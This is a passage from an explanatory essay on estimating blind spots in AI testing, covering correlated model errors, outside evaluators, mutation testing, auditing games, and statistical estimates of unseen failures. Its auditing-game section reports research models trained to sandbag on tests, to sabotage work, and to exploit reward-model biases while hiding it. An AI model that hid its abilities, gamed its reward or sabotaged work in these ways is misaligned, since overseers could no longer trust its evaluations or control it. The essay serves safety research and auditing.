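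Evidence conflicts on whether better models fail in more similar ways. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. The study used published answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13%.

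Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures for accurate models, which would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model from another company will make unrelated mistakes.

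This matters most when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues had several models act as judges, each using its own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. If the shop's assistant and its judge both treat confirming a neighbour's address as harmless, the judge will miss the leak no matter how many conversations the shop tests. Using a judge from another company makes this less likely, but having a person check a sample of the conversations the judge passed would give better protection.

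These studies measured mistakes in programs and answers, so they are indirect evidence about what AI testers miss. In the TestPrism experiment, which is more direct evidence, agents wrote better tests after comparing their work, but a comparison can't reveal a mistake they all share.

### Testers from outside the company

A company's own testers often use the same tools and list of risks as its developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to avoid this by running their own safety evaluations on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Each published its results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the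 questions in a test for false statements, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

One company's tests can therefore expose weaknesses in another's models. These weaknesses may not have been blind spots, because the company that made the model may have known about them and accepted them. Each company had also developed its tests mainly with its own models in mind, so the results don't rank the models fairly. In a stronger experiment, each company would write down what it expected the other to find before either saw the results.

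Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, bring in many more people without the organisation having to decide who will look or how. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same bounty programme falls quickly. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remain.

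This gives organisations a reason to keep attracting new participants. Someone who has tried all their ideas will find little more, while a newcomer may know a different technique. But newcomers also face a harder search once others have found the easy bugs, and the study can't separate the value of their different ideas from the value of extra hours. Payment rules also limit what people look for. A bounty for security flaws, for example, would not have rewarded anyone for reporting that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

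### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders can test only what a company lets them use. In early 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Someone using only the public products could not have tested unreleased models. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

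Evaluators can also examine a company's own argument that its models are safe. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on unpublished material from an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That material included five passages missing from the public sabotage report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report, and promised another review if the revisions materially affected METR's opinions.

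This kind of review lets outsiders question assumptions the company has written down. It may be worse at revealing risks the company never considered, because reviewers start from the company's account of what could go wrong. METR's questions and its own tests of the models can partly make up for this.

Independent evaluators gained closer access later in the year. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential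 information and ask for delays.

Outside testers are supposed to catch failures that a company doesn't expect, but the agreed scope can leave out an area because the company expects no trouble there. Companies that hire the same evaluator may also share its blind spots. METR can compare what it sees at Anthropic and OpenAI, but a test that its staff never think of may be missing from both. Goodfire, which studies the internal calculations of models, may find failures that a second team writing prompts would miss, just as a code checker added more than a second tester in the railway experiment.

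## How to estimate what a suite has missed

However many people and programs they use to test a system, developers eventually have to stop, and they want to know how much they have missed. They can plant faults and count how many the tests find, or extrapolate from the failures they have already found. They can also write down the assumptions behind their tests and try to prove them wrong.

### Planted faults in code

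Suppose the shop's developers plant 20 leaks in a copy of the assistant. Their tests find 15 of these and 30 real leaks. If planted and real leaks are equally hard to find, the tests have found about three quarters of the real ones, so there are about 40 in total and the tests have missed about 10.

Mutation testing automates the planting. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a different number or a deleted statement. Testers call these copies mutants. If every test passes on a mutant, the mutant has "survived", which usually means that no test checks the behaviour it changed. (Some changes make no difference to what the program does, and no test can detect those.)

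In a correct leap-year function, for example, the tool might change 400 to 401. The mutant gets 2000 wrong, so if it survives, the developer knows to add a test for 2000. In the faulty version that checks only for divisibility by 4, the tool can change the 4 to a 5, and a test for 2024 will detect the change. But the tool has no 100 or 400 to change, so the suite can get a perfect score without a test for 1900.

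Mutants still resemble many real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants linked to it. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants.

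Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar share at Google. For 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs, mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant when the bug entered the code, and the tests added with the fix detected that mutant. The researchers inspected 50 of the other bugs and found no obvious kind of mutant that would have helped with 23, which suggests that the same is true of about 14% of all the bugs. Some bugs of this sort are mistakes in the specification. Petrović and colleagues write that mutation testing can help show whether developers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the correct algorithm.

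Language models can plant bugs that are harder to catch. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked five models for bugs that a function's existing tests would miss, then used much larger suites to confirm that the bugs were real. When the models could see the existing tests, they succeeded 87.7% of the time on one set of problems and 79.1% on another, compared with 12.2% and 23.0% when they couldn't. Asking for such bugs is a good way to find gaps in a suite, but a poor way to estimate how many real bugs remain, because programmers don't choose their mistakes to evade the tests.

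### Hidden flaws in models

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who haven't been told about it try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025, training a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the biases were fictional, so outsiders couldn't recognise the behaviour from the answers alone. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

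People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can start afresh each time. It solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

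In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' job harder by including three benign models among the five that a red team prepared. The other two were sandbagging, which means hiding their abilities during tests. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign models. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran an agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

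| Game | Auditors and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Three or four people with the models' weights, but not allowed to train them; 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, now allowed to train the models; 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with about 2,100 conversations from an auditing agent; two hours | 5 of 5 |
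| Sheshadri and colleagues | An agent that could only chat with the model | Behaviour found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | The same agent, with a second model writing varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

After the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors were confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, but that model was one of the sandbaggers. In the second phase, they trained it on a single correct answer, saw its scores jump, and realised their mistake.

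In the sabotage game, the human auditor did better than the agent alone, which exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations for the other two, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The auditor found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Auditors' expectations mattered in these games too. One of the 56 models only praised Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. An agent that only chatted with the model rarely tried posing as an Anthropic researcher. With another tool, the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because it no longer had to guess the trigger.

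### Whether planted flaws resemble unexpected ones

People can only plant flaws they have thought of. The 14 behaviours include flattery, invented citations and deferring to users who are wrong, all of which the auditors had probably heard of. If the people who plant flaws and the people who look for them have read the same papers, a high success rate may be little evidence of how well auditors would find failures that neither group has imagined. The auditors also know that some model in the game has a flaw.

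How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easily it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same 14 behaviours into models in different ways. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. They warn that narrow training may leave traces that make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that develop naturally. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers may have been harder to detect than accidental ones because the red team trained them directly to underperform.

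Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that faults planted by experienced engineers were harder to detect than real faults, while mutants were about as easy to detect as real ones. The real faults all came from one program and the engineers' faults from seven much smaller ones, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap in difficulty. Ahmed (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, says it is unclear whether mutants of neural networks resemble real faults at all.

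It is therefore hard to say whether the 58% success rate overestimates or underestimates how often audits would find real flaws. The games are more useful for comparing tools. A failure in one is more informative than a success, because an audit that misses a planted saboteur would probably miss some real ones, while an audit that finds it may still miss a different kind. Developers could also reuse real failures. For example, OpenAI could give auditing agents the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, whose flaw nobody designed, provided the agents had never heard of it.

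### Good-Turing estimates

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 random tests, each showing at most one type of failure, and 12 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will show a new type of failure as 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why, pick one of the 1,000 tests at random and pretend that it came last. The chance that it showed a type of failure missing from the other 999 is exactly 12 in 1,000. The next test comes from the same source, so it is in nearly the same position. In symbols, if type *i* appears in a test with probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in *n* tests is

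n × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Dividing by *n* gives the average chance that a test shows a type that *n* − 1 other tests all missed.

The 1.2% is the combined chance of all the unseen types, so it doesn't show how many there are. It could come from 12 types with a 0.1% chance each or 120 types with a 0.01% chance each. The statistician Anne Chao devised a way to estimate the minimum number of unseen types from the numbers seen once and twice. With 12 types seen once and nine seen twice, the estimated minimum is 12²/(2 × 9) = 8 unseen types.

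Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species they have yet to find in a rainforest. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, treating each input as a captured animal and each path through the program, for example, as a species. This helps when there are no failures to count. If a fuzzer tries a million inputs and 50 paths appear exactly once, the chance that the next input reveals something new is about 0.005%. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, this is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, since the first error would be something new.

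Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs. This was a demanding test because the fuzzer chose inputs based on earlier results, while the simple theory assumes random inputs.

The shop also has to decide what counts as a type when it tests a chatbot. If it treats every leak with different wording as a new type, nearly every type will appear only once and the estimate will be high. If it treats all leaks as one type, the estimate will fall to zero after the second leak.

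### Overlap between testers

Suppose one tester finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first tester found 20 of the second's 30, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the failures, there are 60 in total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the testers found 50, so about ten remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The calculation is the same as for planted leaks, with the second tester's findings in place of the planted ones.

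The method assumes that the first tester's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the second found it. But testers tend to miss the same failures. In the earlier example with easy and hard failures, each tester finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If there are 50 of each kind, each tester finds 50 failures, and on average they share 41. The estimate is then 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The testers have found 59 between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when 41 of the 100 do.

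Testers with opposite strengths make the estimate too high. For example, if there are 100 failures, and one tester finds 90% of the first half and 10% of the second while the other does the reverse, each finds 50, they share nine on average, and the estimate is 278. A large overlap is therefore reassuring only if the testers had different ideas about where to look. If neither would think to test in Spanish, leaks in Spanish don't affect the estimate.

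### Forecasting rare behaviour

If the shop samples 1,000 conversations and sees no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no leaks about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000). At 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean 300 leaks a day. Plain sampling is even less help with very rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

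*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each request by measuring how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour, even when the model usually refuses. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities rises as more requests are tried.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests leads to a leak once in 10,000 replies, or 10^−4, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000, or 10^−3. Under their method, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here it fell from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters:

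| Requests | Exponent | Chance of a leak from the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

The real method takes logarithms twice, then fits a line to the ten highest results instead of to two points. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

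These forecasts show that a failure can matter even if a small test didn't reveal it. But the researchers still had to choose which behaviour to measure, and they assumed that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution. That assumption would not hold if attackers adapted to the model's replies.

Good-Turing estimates have the same limitation. If the shop draws its tests from English-only logs, the estimate can approach zero while the assistant leaks in Spanish every day. More English tests will make the estimate more precise but won't make it apply to Spanish. Only tests from another source, such as a sample of current conversations or the dialogues that users flag, can reveal this mistake.

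### Doubts and predictions on record

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics then look for "defeaters", or doubts that would undermine the argument. The shop's developers might claim that the assistant never reveals another customer's details, and list what they are assuming:

| Assumption | Doubt | Check |
|---|---|---|
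| A rule that holds in English holds in every language. | The model may have learned the rule mainly from English examples. | Test the languages that customers use. |
| The judge recognises every leak. | It may accept a reply that only confirms an address. | Add known leaks to old conversations and count how many it flags. |
| A customer's order contains only that customer's details. | Couriers may name neighbours in delivery notes. | Search the notes for other names and addresses. |

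Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, say developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so outsiders should also examine the argument with the explicit goal of finding flaws. They also tried to quantify the remaining doubt in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, where the argument had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If they were 95% confident in each, their confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%.

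Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can often justify 99.3%, especially for judgements about the future. The calculation also covers only the listed components, so a missing assumption doesn't lower the result. Their work shows how to apply the method but doesn't test whether critics find failures that tests miss. They report, however, that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even when the numbers aren't credible.

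Developers can also write down where they expect failures, and how confident they are, before they see any results. This can expose overconfidence, as it did in the sandbagging game. In the first phase, the auditors put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models. One way to score such predictions is to count sandbagging as 1 and benign as 0, then average the squared differences between the probabilities and the answers. The auditors scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, while answering 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. They may have exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90% for a detection to count. Even so, the written probabilities show that their evidence was much weaker than they thought.

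None of these studies compares teams that recorded predictions with teams that didn't, so we don't yet know whether recording predictions leads to better tests. Trying it takes little effort. The shop's developers could list the kinds of failure they expect, then have people who haven't seen the list judge a random sample of real conversations. If the sample contains ten failures and eight fit nothing on the list, the developers should stop writing tests from the list and read those eight conversations.
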